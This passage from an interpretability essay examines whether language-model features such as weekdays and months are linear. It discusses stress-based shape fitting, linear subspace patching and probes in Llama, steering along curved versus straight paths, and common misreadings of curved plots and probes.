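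1. The researchers state how far apart any two labels should be. For weekdays on a ring, Sunday and Monday are neighbours; on a line, they are at opposite ends.
2. The method arranges points so that their distances match the stated ones as well as possible. This gives the ideal shape.
3. It learns a linear map from the activations to that shape.
4. It measures the stress, which is the mismatch between the distances after mapping and the stated distances.
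5. The researchers repeat this for other shapes and prefer the one with the lowest stress.

Low stress means that weighted sums recover each point's position on the shape, so the linear readout succeeds. If a ring fits better than a line, that is evidence against a one-dimensional account of the feature but not against the generalised hypothesis.

The method needs enough data to tell shapes apart. If we first averaged the activations for each weekday, a linear map could send the seven averages to a ring, a line or any other arrangement, so every shape would have zero stress. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that several shapes can fit a feature, and they use statistical tests to choose between them. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) credits them with finding manifolds that have measurable causal effects, which a shape fitted to noise would be unlikely to have.

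### Linear tools for a nonlinear sum

The work of Feucht and colleagues is an even odder choice for a list of counterexamples, since they used linear tools throughout. To locate the starting month in Llama's activations, they learned a linear subspace and copied only the part of the activation inside it from one prompt to another. Copying it just before the feed-forward part of layer 18 had the predicted effect in over 95% of cases, for both starting points and durations.

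The subspaces for months and weekdays had eight dimensions, but eight was the largest number tried for these tasks. The largest number usually worked best, so this result does not measure the dimension of the span.

They also trained probes on ordinary addition problems to recover the cosine and sine of the sum for various periods. The probes' vectors then steered answers about months, weekdays and hours, although the probes were not trained on such questions. This is good evidence of a shared code that is linear in those cosines and sines.

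Feucht and colleagues set the radius of each circle to ten times its natural size to make steering work. The answers still moved to the intended values, as expected if a longer vector means the same thing more strongly. But this is weak evidence for scaling, because a model that reads only the angle would behave the same way. They also note that needing such a large factor suggests these features alone may not fully override later computation.

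The nonlinear part is the addition. Each neuron in this layer multiplies one weighted sum of the activation by a nonlinear function of another, the kind of operation the cosine formula requires. The paper refutes the assumption that a circle at the word "August" means the model calculates by rotating around that circle, but it supports the generalised hypothesis.

### Straight paths and flat subspaces

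Wurgaft and colleagues argue that steering requires the right geometry and not just the right direction. They describe the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that concepts lie along single, nearly orthogonal directions, and their evidence counts against that version. For four tasks they measured how well distances between activations correlate with differences in the model's output:

| Task | Along the fitted curve | In a straight line |
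|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The generalised hypothesis does not predict that straight paths will work. In the simplified week, the straight path from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the circle's centre, where no weekday lies. The path leaves the circle but stays in the plane, which is the subspace that contains the circle.

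The experiment could not have found a curve that needs a large subspace, because it used splines to fit each curve to the average activations for the possible answers. Every point on such a spline is a weighted sum of those averages, with weights that add up to one. A curve through seven weekday averages can therefore span at most six dimensions, and a curve through twelve month averages at most eleven, however the model stores the days or months.

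Their interventions also don't test whether a shift along the curve adds to the other features, because replacing the activation with a point on the path removes those features.

### Common misreadings

The most common mistake is to take a curved plot as proof of nonlinearity. A plot of one feature shows how the activation changes with that feature's value, but not how the feature combines with others, because the others are held fixed or averaged out. A plot can also make a straight code look curved if researchers rescale the vectors to length one first. For example, if a network stores the values 0, 1 and 2 on a straight line at (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2), rescaling moves them to (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.45, 0.89), which lie on an arc.

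A representation can also look straight when plotted without being linear. For example, a code that stores the digits 3 and 7 as 3.7 puts all 100 pairs of digits on a straight line, but no weighted sum can recover the second digit.

Researchers also mistake a good linear probe for proof that a feature has a single direction. A probe for a yes-or-no question always returns one weight vector, however many dimensions the feature spans. Checking the result by removing the probe's direction from the activations and training a new probe can also mislead. In the simplified week, a probe for Monday uses the first coordinate. Without that coordinate, Monday lies between the other days on a line, so no threshold can separate it from them, and the removed direction seems to have been the whole feature. However, a probe can use the second coordinate to separate Tuesday from Sunday perfectly. The check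 therefore has to cover all values of the feature, not just the one the original probe was trained to detect.

Readers can easily mistake the two principal components shown in a flat plot for the whole feature. For example, the weekday plane leaves out nearly all the information about the time of day in Llama's activation for "Wednesday".
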